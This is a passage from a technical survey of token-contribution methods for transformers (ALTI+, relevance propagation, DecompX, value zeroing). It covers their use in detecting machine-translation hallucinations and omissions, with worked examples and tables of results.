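Information flow routes did worse than random on two of the three datasets and worse than plain attention on all three. This reverses ALTI's results for BERT, but it is hard to tell how much of the reversal is due to the distance metric. Ferrando and Voita designed their method mainly to find important connections inside the model, while Jantsch and colleagues used it as a baseline for ranking words.

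Information flow routes also differ from ALTI in that they score each head's vector separately and then add the scores, whereas ALTI adds up a token's vectors from all heads before measuring the distance. If a token pushes the output one way through one head and the opposite way through another, the cut-off removes the opposing part and leaves the supporting part at full value. Jantsch and colleagues did not test a version that combines the heads first, so the poor results could come from the distance, the separate scoring of heads or the change to a much larger decoder.

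## Source and target-prefix contributions in machine translation

ALTI was designed for encoders, which have a single input. The decoder of a translation model has two inputs, the source sentence and the target prefix. The source determines what the translation should mean, and the prefix shows what is already translated and limits which continuations are grammatical. If the prefix has too much influence, the model can hallucinate, producing fluent text that has little to do with the source.

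Attention weights cannot show how much the source and the target prefix each contribute to a prediction. At each position, the cross-attention weights sum to 1 over the source tokens and the self-attention weights sum to 1 over the prefix, however much each input affects the next word. The residual connection, which carries the prefix past the cross-attention block, has no attention weight. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's noise test gives a number for each input, but the two numbers come from separate experiments and are not shares of a total.

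### Relevance propagation

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, obtained such shares with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from computer vision. LRP starts with the logit of the word that the model ranks first and passes it backward as "relevance". Each neuron distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportions that sum to 1, so the total f stays the same in every layer:

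f = … = Σ_i R_i^(l+1) = Σ_i R_i^(l) = … = Σ_i R_i^(1)

In a translation model, relevance moves down through the decoder, and at each layer some of it passes through cross-attention into the encoder and on to the source tokens. The rest ends up on the prefix tokens. With the total set to 1, the two shares at every step t satisfy

R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1.

This equation guarantees that the shares add up, but it doesn't guarantee that the split is right, because several rules for distributing relevance satisfy it and can give different answers. Suppose two source neurons add 3 and −2 to a neuron, and a prefix neuron adds 1. Voita and colleagues use a rule that counts only positive inputs, which gives the source 3/4 and the prefix 1/4. If the signed inputs were added, each side would contribute 1 and get half. A third rule, which treats positive and negative inputs as equally important,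 would give the source 7/8. Voita and colleagues rejected that rule because its heat maps did not look reasonable, which is a judgment of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

In English–French models trained for the study, the source's average share over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length fell as the translation grew longer. It dropped sharply at the final step, when the model produces the end-of-sentence token. The decline is expected because a longer prefix leaves less uncertainty about the source and constrains the grammar more.

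Within the source, the end token contributed the most, followed by the two tokens before it. Voita and colleagues suggest that these tokens help the model track the distance to the end of the sentence. This result is hard to reconcile with the near-zero value vectors that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found for the end token in German–English models. The difference could come from the models or the methods.

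As training data grew from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, models relied more on the source and concentrated their source contributions on fewer tokens. During training of the model with 1 million pairs, the source's share first fell while contributions became more concentrated. Both trends then reversed, and a third stage brought only small changes. This pattern would fit a model that learns to write plausible French before it learns to translate, but the shares alone don't establish that.

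When Voita and colleagues gave the decoder the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share of the contribution dropped at every position, even if the prefix was only one token long. The share was higher with prefixes the model had generated itself than with prefixes from human translations, perhaps because the model's sentences are simpler.

During standard training, a decoder sees only correct prefixes, but in use it continues from its own, possibly faulty, output. Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch by training the model on its own translations. It raised the source's share and kept that share higher after a random prefix than any other training method compared. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the share. Wang and Sennrich had already found that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations, so these results give some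 support for treating a low source share as a warning sign of hallucination.

### How ALTI+ joins the encoder and decoder

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, extended ALTI to encoder-decoder models. Their method, ALTI+, splits the vectors in each attention block instead of passing a logit backward. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which LRP includes.

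1. It writes the self-attention block's output as a sum with one vector per prefix token. The residual vector counts toward the most recent token. ALTI's distance to the output turns these vectors into shares.
2. It writes the cross-attention block's output as a sum with one vector per encoder output, plus the residual vector, which is the result of step 1. The shares of all these vectors together sum to 1, so this step puts source and prefix on a common scale.
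3. It divides the residual vector's share among the prefix tokens, using the proportions from step 1.

The encoder needs separate treatment because its output at one position already mixes several source words. ALTI+ computes the encoder's scores by ordinary rollout, giving a matrix E. Let S_l hold layer l's shares for the encoder outputs and P_l its shares for the decoder positions. The source scores after layer l are then

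R_l = P_l R_(l−1) + S_l E, with R_1 = S_1 E.

The first term accounts for source information that earlier decoder layers received, and the second adds what the current layer receives from the encoder. The prefix scores are the product of the P matrices.

Suppose a two-layer decoder is translating "das Haus". It has received a start token and "the", and should now predict "house". The first encoder output is 0.8 "das" and 0.2 "Haus", and the second is 0.3 "das" and 0.7 "Haus".

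| Layer and position | First encoder output | Second encoder output | Start position | "the" position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 1, start | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| layer 1, "the" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| layer 2, "the" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Multiplying the encoder shares by E gives "das" and "Haus" scores of (0.35, 0.15) in the first row, (0.17, 0.23) in the second and (0.20, 0.30) in the third. The source scores at the top are therefore

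0.1 × (0.35, 0.15) + 0.4 × (0.17, 0.23) + (0.20, 0.30) = (0.303, 0.407).

For the start token and "the", the scores are

0.1 × (0.5, 0) + 0.4 × (0.15, 0.45) = (0.11, 0.18).

The source contributes 0.71 and the target prefix 0.29. Counting only the second layer would give each half, but the decoder's vectors already contain source information from the first layer.

The same arithmetic makes the source share depend on depth. If every decoder layer took only 20% from the encoder, the source would have 74% after six layers (1 − 0.8^6) and 93% after twelve. Source shares are therefore safer to compare within one model than between models of different depths.

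### What ALTI+ found

Ferrando and colleagues tested the cross-attention shares on the German–English alignments that Kobayashi and colleagues had used. In the fifth of six decoder layers, the alignment error rate was 38.8 for ALTI+, 41.4 for norms, 42.5 for norms with the residual connection and normalization, and 47.7 for attention weights. Masking the end token and final period lowered the error rate for attention weights to 39.3, so much of ALTI+'s advantage over them may come from assigning almost no contribution to the end token.

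The end token's attention weight correlates strongly with the residual connection's share in almost every layer. Ferrando and colleagues take this as support for the earlier idea that attending to the end token lets the prefix dominate. However, the correlation is partly built in. The end token's vector is near zero, so attention to it leaves less weight for the other source tokens and raises the residual share. The correlation confirms that attention to the end token has this effect, but not that the effect serves a purpose.

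They also measured how much of each encoder output comes from the source token at the same position. This share was 41% in the last layer of the German–English model and above 47% in M2M, a multilingual model with 418 million parameters, even though M2M's encoder has 12 layers. These figures are far above the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues reported for BERT, but both the models and the methods differ.

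Ferrando and colleagues compared source shares in M2M, a model that translates between 100 languages, for English paired with French, Spanish, Zulu and Xhosa. The French and Spanish pairs, with more than 100 million training examples per language, behaved alike. For Zulu and Xhosa, which have fewer than 1 million, the source share was much lower when translating from English than into it. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a rarely seen language affects the model much like a corrupted prefix, but stress that this needs more research.

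One test of ALTI+ inserted an unknown-word symbol into the German–English model's target prefix and selected cases in which a reasonable translation turned into a nearly unrelated one. The source sentence's share of the contributions fell in these cases. This shows that ALTI+ responds to hallucinations caused by a bad prefix, but hallucinations in ordinary use may have other causes.

### Low source share as a hallucination detector

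In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), Dale, Voita and colleagues tested ALTI+ on hallucinations that a model had produced without such interference. They used 3,415 professionally annotated German–English translations, which earlier researchers had picked from 1.8 million because various detectors had flagged them as suspicious. In one, a German sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows to enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

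The detector adds up the source tokens' contributions for each translated token and averages the totals over the translation. A low average suggests a hallucination. The table compares the detector with four alternatives. Sequence log-probability is the average log-probability the model assigns to the words of its translation. The other three use outside models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality, LaBSE measures how similar two sentences are across languages, and XNLI estimates whether each sentence implies the other.

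AUC is the probability, in percent, that a hallucination gets a more suspicious score than a translation that isn't a hallucination, so 50 is chance. Precision is the proportion of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector catches 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
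| ALTI+ | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| sequence log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

For fully detached hallucinations, in which nothing in the translation comes from the source, ALTI+ had more than twice the precision of log-probability and nearly matched LaBSE. Over all hallucinations, it was no better than log-probability and clearly worse than LaBSE and XNLI. The precision figures come from a set chosen to contain many bad translations, so they may not hold in everyday use, where hallucinations are much rarer.

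Dale and colleagues also used the score to repair translations. They generated ten alternatives for each sentence by running the model with some neurons randomly switched off, then kept the one with the highest source share. Human judges rated the results for 200 sentences. Correct translations rose from 20% to 49% with ALTI+, 54% with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE. All three methods cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. ALTI+ is thus good at avoiding the worst translations but less good at choosing among the rest.

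Averaging over the whole translation explains part of this weakness, because a few well-supported words can hide an invented phrase. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) broke down the results on the same data by type of hallucination. Their own detector uses only raw cross-attention, measuring how far a translation's attention distribution over the source is from uniform and from the distributions of good translations. The table gives the AUC.

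| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 84.3 | 98.2 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| unusual attention | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

Raw attention did better than ALTI+ overall, but this may not count against contribution measures. The detector checks only whether an attention pattern is unusual, which can be a useful warning even if the attention weights do not measure contributions. A larger test showed that the detector can fail when the usual pattern is different.

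### Eighteen translation directions

In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) collected human annotations of translations by NLLB, a multilingual model from Meta. They covered 18 translation directions, including some with little training data, such as English to Yoruba. The score is the proportion of pairs of translations with different severity that a detector ranks in the right order, so 0.5 is again chance.

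| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Induced hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| sequence log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| ALTI+, source share | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| ALTI+, use of each source token | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| unusual attention | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The attention-based detector fell almost to chance on natural hallucinations. In NLLB, most heads put about 75% of their cross-attention on the end token, which may hide differences between good and bad translations. However, leaving that token out hardly helped. ALTI+ did better than the attention-based detector but worse than simple log-probability. The best detector overall was BLASER-QE, which predicts similarity of meaning from multilingual sentence vectors. Most other outside models did much worse on languages with little data, where methods that use only the translation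 model have an advantage.

Dale and colleagues induced hallucinations by multiplying the output of every cross-attention block by 0.3. ALTI+ detected these hallucinations better than log-probability did, but the test is biased toward ALTI+ because shrinking the cross-attention output directly reduces the quantity that ALTI+ measures. The ranking reversed on natural hallucinations, which is a good reason to distrust tests on artificial ones, including the early tests that used corrupted prefixes.

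ALTI+ was more useful for finding *omissions*, parts of the source that are missing from the translation. Dale and colleagues reversed the calculation to measure how much each source token contributed to the whole translation. This version detected natural omissions better than all the other methods. ALTI+ also beat log-probability at picking out individual hallucinated or omitted words, and combining the two worked better still. However, the contributions tend to be low at the ends of words, because the model can often complete a word from its first pieces without the source.

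In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on patterns of token contributions instead of one total. It beat detectors based on quality estimation and large pre-trained models for English–Chinese and German–English. Partial errors remain hard to detect in more recent work on attention. The detector in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) uses all six decoder layers, and its AUC is 0.957 for fully detached translations but 0.672 for strongly detached ones and 0.568 for repetitions.

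### When source and prefix share one sequence

In large language models, the same layers process the source and the translation, as *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) describes. Splitting credit between them is simpler in one respect, because a single table of token-to-token scores covers both and one can add up the columns for each. But the prompt may also contain instructions and sample translations, so a low source share no longer implies a high prefix share.

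Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, applied ALTI to Llama-2 7B and to Tower 7B, a version of Llama-2 trained further on multilingual and translated text. Each prompt contained five sample translations. In Tower, the source sentence contributed more than any single sample throughout the translation. The target prefix contributed more as it grew longer, and the source contributed less near the end, much as Voita and colleagues had found with LRP in older models.

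Earlier samples contributed more than later ones. In models without training on translated text, the first of the five samples contributed most in over 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. Some of this may come from the method, because rollout in decoders tends to concentrate scores on early tokens. Zaranis and colleagues concluded that position alone cannot explain the pattern, because a task description placed before the samples contributed little. However, they sum scores over tokens, and the description is only one short sentence, so its low total is weak evidence against a position effect. In a stronger test, the last sample contained the sentence to be translated and its translation. This greatly reduced the advantage of early samples, which shows that the scores also depend on content.

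A low source share detected fully detached hallucinations well in Tower, with an AUC of 97.3 for German to English and 88.7 for English to Russian. In Llama-2, the AUC for English to Russian was 52.3, about chance. The results differ because Tower's hallucinations were usually exact copies of a sample translation, which draw heavily on that sample and little on the source, while Llama-2's usually were not. The labels came from Llama-3 70B, not from human annotators.

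Errors in newer systems may be harder to catch this way. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) notes that language models often add material that is only partly detached from the source. ALTI+ did poorly on this kind of error in older models. Some evidence suggests that the idea also applies to other inputs. In sign language translation, where a video encoder supplies the source, *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) found more hallucinations when the decoder relied less on the video.

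Changing the model's access to the source measures its reliance on the source more directly. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) blocks attention from the translation to the matching source sentences in the middle eight layers, leaves the prefix available, and measures how much worse the model predicts a fixed translation. It then subtracts the effect of doing the same with an unrelated source, to remove the damage that blocking attention causes by itself. The result is a change in prediction loss rather than a share of contributions, so it does not depend on a contribution metric or on rollout.

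## DecompX and contributions through feed-forward blocks

GlobEnc, ALTI and ALTI+ track token contributions through attention but leave out what the feed-forward blocks add. These blocks hold about two thirds of the weights in a BERT layer. Mickus and colleagues described their output as the "single bottleneck" that kept them from writing BERT's vectors entirely as sums of linear terms. In 2023, Modarressi and colleagues, who had developed GlobEnc, overcame this limitation with DecompX. The method carries a separate vector for each input token through the whole model and produces a signed contribution from each token to each class's logit.

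### Why a nonlinear function has no unique split

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* that only one way of splitting a linear function's output among its inputs meets two basic conditions. Each input must start out as its own part, and the parts must be added and multiplied by matrices in the same way as the vectors they make up. A nonlinear function has no such unique split, because the effect of one part depends on which other parts are present.

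One way to assign credit is to add the parts one at a time and record how much each changes the output. The table shows this calculation for ReLU, the function max(0, x), with one part from each of two tokens.

| Parts | Output | Credit if token 1 comes first | Credit if token 2 comes first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 3 and −2 | 1 and 0 | 2 and −1 |
| 2 and −3 | 0 | 2 and −2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |

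Every pair of credits adds up to the correct output, so meeting this requirement doesn't show which pair is best. The last column gives the Shapley values, a solution from game theory that averages over all possible orders of adding the tokens. They treat the tokens evenly, but computing them for 20 tokens requires evaluating about a million combinations for every neuron.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present. When both are present, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. Scores that match the individual effects are both 0, so they cannot add up to the joint effect.

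### One vector per token through the whole model

For every position i, DecompX keeps one vector x_i,k for each input token k. These vectors always add up to the vector the model computed at position i. At the start, x_i,i is the whole embedding at position i, and the other vectors for that position are zero. Each layer then updates these vectors.

1. Attention moves them between positions. Token k's part at position i becomes Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h x_j,k W_V^h W_O^h, with the attention weights frozen at the values the model computed.
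2. The residual connection adds token k's old part at position i.
3. Layer normalization splits exactly, using the standard deviation of the whole vector.
4. The feed-forward block multiplies each part by its first matrix, applies a rule for the nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by its second matrix.
5. The second residual connection and normalization work like the first.

After the last layer, DecompX takes the parts at the classification token and passes them through the classifier. BERT's classifier consists of a matrix, the nonlinear function tanh and a final matrix with one output per class. This gives each token one number per class, and the numbers for each class add up to its logit.

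Using the classifier removes the need for a separate contribution metric. Suppose a review's final vector has the parts (−1, 2) from "dull" and (2, 1) from "charming", and the logit for "negative" is the dot product with (−1, 1). This example leaves out tanh and the first matrix. Both parts have a length of about 2.24, so a norm would rank the words equally. However, "dull" contributes 3 to the logit and "charming" contributes −1, for a total of 2, so "dull" supports the negative class and "charming" opposes it.

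GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each vector to a number within a layer and then combine the layers by rollout. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), a study of how to shorten prompts, explains that this can lose information that DecompX keeps by passing the vectors themselves from layer to layer. Suppose that after the first layer, position 2 holds (2, 0) from token A and (0, 2) from token B. In the second layer, position 1 attends to position 2 through a head that copies the first entry and discards the second, so everything that arrives at position 1 comes from A. Rollout still gives A and B half the credit each, because it carries forward only their equal shares at position 2.

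Rollout also cannot show cancellation between layers. If a token reaches the top layer along two paths that bring opposite vectors, rollout gives both paths positive scores and adds them, which produces a large contribution. DecompX adds the vectors before measuring the contribution, so they cancel.

DecompX uses a lot of memory because a text of N tokens needs N² vectors per layer instead of N. Inside a feed-forward block, each of these vectors has 3,072 entries. At BERT's maximum of 512 tokens, that makes about 805 million numbers for one block, or 3.2 gigabytes at standard precision. This helps explain why Ferreira and colleagues had trouble running DecompX on long texts.

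### The slope rule

Inside the feed-forward block, let ζ be a neuron's total input and ζ_k the part of it that comes from token k. If f is the nonlinear function, DecompX computes

θ = f(ζ) / ζ

and gives token k the part θ ζ_k. Since the parts ζ_k add up to ζ, the new parts add up to θ ζ, which is f(ζ). On a graph of f, θ is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point the neuron has reached.

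With ReLU, the slope rule either keeps all the parts or sets them all to 0. Parts of 3 and −2 sum to 1, so θ is 1 and both parts pass through unchanged. Parts of 2 and −3 sum to −1, so θ is 0 and both become 0, as if neither token had affected the neuron. But the neuron would have output 2 without the second token. The Shapley values of 1 and −1 show this suppression.

BERT uses GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU defined as f(x) = x Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The slope is therefore Φ(ζ). For parts 2 and −3, which sum to −1, the slope is 0.16, which gives contributions of 0.32 and −0.48. The second token's contribution still reflects some of its suppression, but it is much smaller than the token's actual effect, and it shrinks quickly as the sum becomes more negative. At a sum of −3, the slope is 0.001.

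Because Φ(ζ) lies between 0 and 1, a part can shrink at this step but cannot grow or change sign. Dividing by a ζ close to zero is also safe, since the slope approaches 0.5. The same rule applies to tanh in the classifier, where the slope also stays between 0 and 1.

Another option is to use the tangent, the line that touches the curve at the neuron's input. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) splits the feed-forward blocks of language models this way. A tangent generally misses the origin, so it leaves an intercept that belongs to no token. For GELU with parts of 3 and −2, the two rules give:

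| Rule | Slope | Token 1 | Token 2 | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| line through the origin | 0.84 | 2.52 | −1.68 | 0 | 0.84 |
| tangent | 1.08 | 3.25 | −2.17 | −0.24 | 0.84 |

The tangent describes the effect of a very small change in a token's part, while the line through the origin divides the whole output among the tokens. For ReLU they agree, because the tangent passes through the origin wherever it is defined. The code that Modarressi and colleagues published on Hugging Face uses the line through the origin by default. It also offers the tangent and a version that treats GELU as ReLU.

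### The same rule from integrated gradients

In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi and colleagues instead decompose the blocks with integrated gradients. They posted the first version in February 2023, before DecompX appeared, and published the paper at a conference in 2024. In the appendix, they call DecompX's treatment of the activation function a coarse approximation, but it is identical to their own.

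Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, which here runs in a straight line from zero to the real input. At a fraction t of the way, every part has the value t ζ_k and the neuron's total input is t ζ. The method therefore gives token k

ζ_k ∫₀¹ f′(t ζ) dt.

The derivative of f(t ζ) with respect to t is ζ f′(t ζ), so the integral equals (f(ζ) − f(0)) / ζ. If f(0) = 0, as it is for ReLU, GELU and tanh, token k gets

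ζ_k f(ζ) / ζ = θ ζ_k,

which is DecompX's rule. The matrices before and after the nonlinear function are linear, so the result holds for the whole block if the biases also start from zero.

This derivation gives the slope rule a better justification than convenience, but the rule also inherits the weaknesses of integrated gradients. The straight path scales all parts up in fixed proportion, so it never includes the case where token 1 is fully present and token 2 is absent, the comparison that would reveal suppression. With ReLU and parts of 2 and −3, the total input is negative everywhere after the start of the path, so the gradient is zero there and both tokens get a contribution of zero. If f(0) ≠ 0, the contributions do not add up to the neuron's full output. The gated feed-forward blocks in many newer language models need another rule.

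*LIG* (2026) instead applies integrated gradients to a BERT layer in two steps. It measures contributions from the layer's input to the attention heads' outputs, and from those outputs to the layer's output, then multiplies the two sets and sums over heads. It also compares the result with integrated gradients computed across the whole layer in one step, which is a useful check because multiplying scores can lose information even within a single layer.

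### Who gets the biases

The learned constants in a transformer don't come from any token, but Mickus and colleagues measured them and found them too large to ignore. Kobayashi and colleagues keep them as a separate term, while DecompX divides them among the tokens so that the token contributions alone add up to the logit.

If b is a bias vector and v_k is token k's part, DecompX gives token k the fraction

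w_k = |v_k · b| / Σ_j |v_j · b|

and replaces v_k with v_k + w_k b. Suppose the bias is (1, 0) and two tokens have the parts (3, 1) and (−1, 2). The dot products are 3 and −1, so the first token receives three quarters of the bias and the second receives one quarter. The parts become (3.75, 1) and (−0.75, 2). A token whose part is perpendicular to the bias gets nothing, while one that points against it gets a share that partly offsets its own contribution.

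The code divides a bias vector among the tokens five times per layer: after attention, in both normalizations, and before and after the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block. BERT-base has 12 layers, so the rule divides 60 bias vectors before the classifier. The Hugging Face settings also allow equal shares, shares based on vector length, or a separate "bias token" that collects all the constants. All of these options produce the same logit, so requiring the contributions to add up to it does little to restrict the explanation.

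Absolute values also make the shares depend on how one groups the tokens. If three word pieces have dot products of 3, −1 and 2 with the bias, the first two together receive 4/6 of the bias. Treated as one word, they have a combined dot product of 2 and receive half. This matters because models often split words into pieces.

DecompX uses the same slope as Kobayashi and colleagues' method because both include the first matrix's bias in the total input ζ. Given the same incoming parts, the two methods differ only in whether they keep the scaled bias separate or attribute it to the tokens.

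*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which presents a method for tracing predictions backward, drops biases from its decomposition because constants carry no information about the particular input. But a bias's effect after a nonlinear function does depend on the input. If a bias adds 1 to a ReLU neuron and the tokens add −2, the output is 0 with or without the bias. If the tokens add 1 instead, the output is 2, and under the slope rule the bias contributes 1 of it.

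Yang and colleagues therefore require the bias's part of the output to be the same whatever the tokens contribute. If b is the part of a neuron's input that comes from biases, they set the bias's part of the output to f(b) and divide the rest among the tokens. Their preferred version gives token k

ζ_k × (f(ζ) − f(b)) / (ζ − b).

Integrated gradients would give this result if the path started from the bias alone instead of from zero. With parts of 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.5, ReLU still outputs 0, but the tokens now get 1 and −1.5 and the bias gets 0.5. The second token's negative score shows that it helped switch off a neuron that would otherwise have been active. If the bias is zero or negative, both tokens again get zero.

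### Tests of faithfulness

Contributions can add up to the logit whether or not they are faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some evaluations reward scores for adding up to the model's output, so methods designed to do so pass trivially. Deletion tests are more informative about faithfulness.

In Modarressi and colleagues' own tests, DecompX consistently beat earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods on several datasets. Edin and colleagues later compared it independently with seven other methods: last-layer attention, three gradient-based methods, and three that remove or mask words. They used twelve models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, trained on five datasets. On 1,000 Yelp reviews, DecompX performed best of the eight methods. Its normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on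 the same movie-review dataset.

The normalization matters because the best possible score differs between models. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models whose correct explanations are known. One gives four features the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing the features in order of importance and averaging the drop in output over the four steps gives a score of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both explanations are perfect, so the scores differ only because the second model depends mostly on one feature.

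Edin and colleagues search for the best and worst removal orders and rescale the score so that the best scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of methods within one model. Existing comparisons between DecompX and other methods on the same model should therefore mostly hold.

The gap between 0.75 and 0.44 remained after rescaling, and every method Edin and colleagues tested did worse on the RoBERTa model. They suspect that this model violates assumptions the methods share, for example that features act independently, but they did not test this. DecompX was the best of the eight methods, but it may still be unreliable for some models.

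Yang and colleagues compared a similar decomposition with GlobEnc. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for sentiment classification after replacing GELU with ReLU, and trained an English–German translation model. With ReLU, their basic method uses the same slopes as DecompX but keeps the biases separate, and their improved method redistributes part of the biases as described above. The table shows the drop in the probability of the model's prediction, in percentage points, when they deleted the top 20% of tokens, or the top four in translation; larger drops are better.

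| Method | Movie-review sentences | Full movie reviews | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 5.7 | 3.3 | 30.4 |
| GlobEnc | 20.1 | 19.8 | not applicable |
| integrated gradients for the whole model | 43.6 | 30.6 | 68.2 |
| removing one token at a time | 53.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| decomposition, biases separate | 48.9 | 81.6 | 67.0 |
| decomposition, biases redistributed | 57.7 | 87.1 | 68.0 |

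Both decompositions did far better than GlobEnc, especially on full reviews. Unlike GlobEnc, they include the feed-forward blocks, carry vectors from layer to layer instead of using rollout, and measure contributions to the logit. The comparison does not show how much each of these changes matters.

The last two rows differ only in how they treat biases. Redistributing the biases raised the score by 8.8 points on single sentences, 5.5 on full reviews and 1.0 in translation. This is good evidence that biases deserve attention in sentiment models, though it does not test DecompX's own sharing rule. Yang and colleagues also tried sharing out the redistributed amount in proportion to absolute values, which did slightly worse than their signed rule on both datasets where they compared the two. The signed rule is also the only one in their framework that gives a group of tokens the same total however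 one divides the input.

In translation, decomposition no longer outperformed integrated gradients. Deleting one token at a time also did well, but the test closely resembles that method when it removes only a few tokens. The main benefit of decomposition was speed. It took about 1.3 seconds per example, compared with 21 for single deletions and 108 for integrated gradients.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows why single deletions can mislead. A review says that if *Solaris* is a failure, it is "a glorious failure". The model classified this positive review as negative, and the prediction changed only when both occurrences of "failure" were masked. Single deletions and integrated gradients did not show the effect of the first occurrence, while the decomposition credited both. This resembles Edin and colleagues' model with two features, either of which is enough.

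Yang and colleagues also measured the target prefix's share of the contributions in 50 hallucinated and 50 sound translations. The average share was higher for hallucinations under all three methods, but only the decomposition, which includes the feed-forward blocks, clearly separated the two groups. This agrees with what Voita and colleagues and the ALTI+ studies found.

*DePass* (2025) extends the approach to larger models. It also keeps one component per input token, and reports better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than other methods on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

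### What feed-forward blocks do to context mixing

Kobayashi and colleagues used their split to study how a layer works rather than to rank input words. They drew token-to-token maps that include the feed-forward block, so one can compare the maps before and after each step in the layer.

A feed-forward block can change these maps even though it cannot bring in information from other positions. After attention, a position's vector already contains parts from many tokens, and the block can strengthen some of them relative to others. Within one neuron, the slope rule scales all parts by the same factor. The balance between tokens can still change because the first matrix distributes their parts differently across neurons, some neurons pass on more than others, and the second matrix recombines the results.

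In the following example, two tokens have parts of equal length when they enter the block. The last row omits centering and division by the standard deviation, and uses learned factors of 0.7 and 1.

| Stage | Part from A | Part from B | A's share of summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the feed-forward block | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 50% |
| feed-forward output alone | (1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 91% |
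| after the residual connection | (3, 0) | (0, 2.1) | 59% |
| after normalization | (2.1, 0) | (0, 2.1) | 50% |

The feed-forward block strongly favors A, but most of this effect disappears when the residual connection adds the parts from before the block. The normalization's learned factors then remove the rest by shrinking the entry that the block enlarged.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks, both in masked models such as BERT and in models that predict the next word, changed the maps to emphasize specific types of linguistic composition, in which tokens combine into larger units such as "soap opera". But the feed-forward block and the components around it tended to cancel each other's effects on the maps. The residual connection has a large effect because its vectors are much longer than the feed-forward output in most layers of BERT. The role of the learned factors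 is similar to a result in GlobEnc, where the two normalizations partly offset each other.

They suggest that the cancellation could mean some of the processing in a layer is redundant. The maps alone cannot establish this, because they show the lengths of the parts but not their directions. Suppose a block and its residual connection together turned one part from (2, 0) into (0, 2) and another from (0, 2) into (−2, 0). The map would stay the same, but the next layer would receive a different vector. To test for redundancy, one would have to remove or alter the blocks and measure how the predictions change.

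The cancellation may also help explain why GlobEnc and ALTI gave useful results without feed-forward blocks. If a layer largely restores the balance between tokens, a method that measures only this balance loses little by skipping the block. Contributions to a logit, however, depend on the direction of each token's final vector. A feed-forward block can change that direction, and even reverse the sign of a token's contribution, while leaving the balance between tokens almost unchanged.

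## Value zeroing and attention knockout

DecompX needs a rule for splitting a feed-forward block's output among tokens, and its rule can hide the effect of a token that suppresses a neuron. An intervention avoids this problem by removing one token's contribution and rerunning the actual computation.

Value zeroing and attention knockout are interventions that cut the link between two tokens in an attention layer. Value zeroing sets a token's value vectors to zero, and attention knockout prevents one position from attending to another. The two methods have different side effects, and for some tokens they give opposite results.

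### Recomputing a layer without one token

Mohebbi and colleagues introduced value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. It scores token j's contribution to position i within one layer.

1. Set token j's value vector to zero in every head. The queries and keys stay the same, and so do all the attention weights.
2. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, both normalizations and the feed-forward block.
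3. Measure the cosine distance between the old output x̃_i and the new output x̃_i^¬j at position i: C_ij = 1 − cos(x̃_i, x̃_i^¬j).

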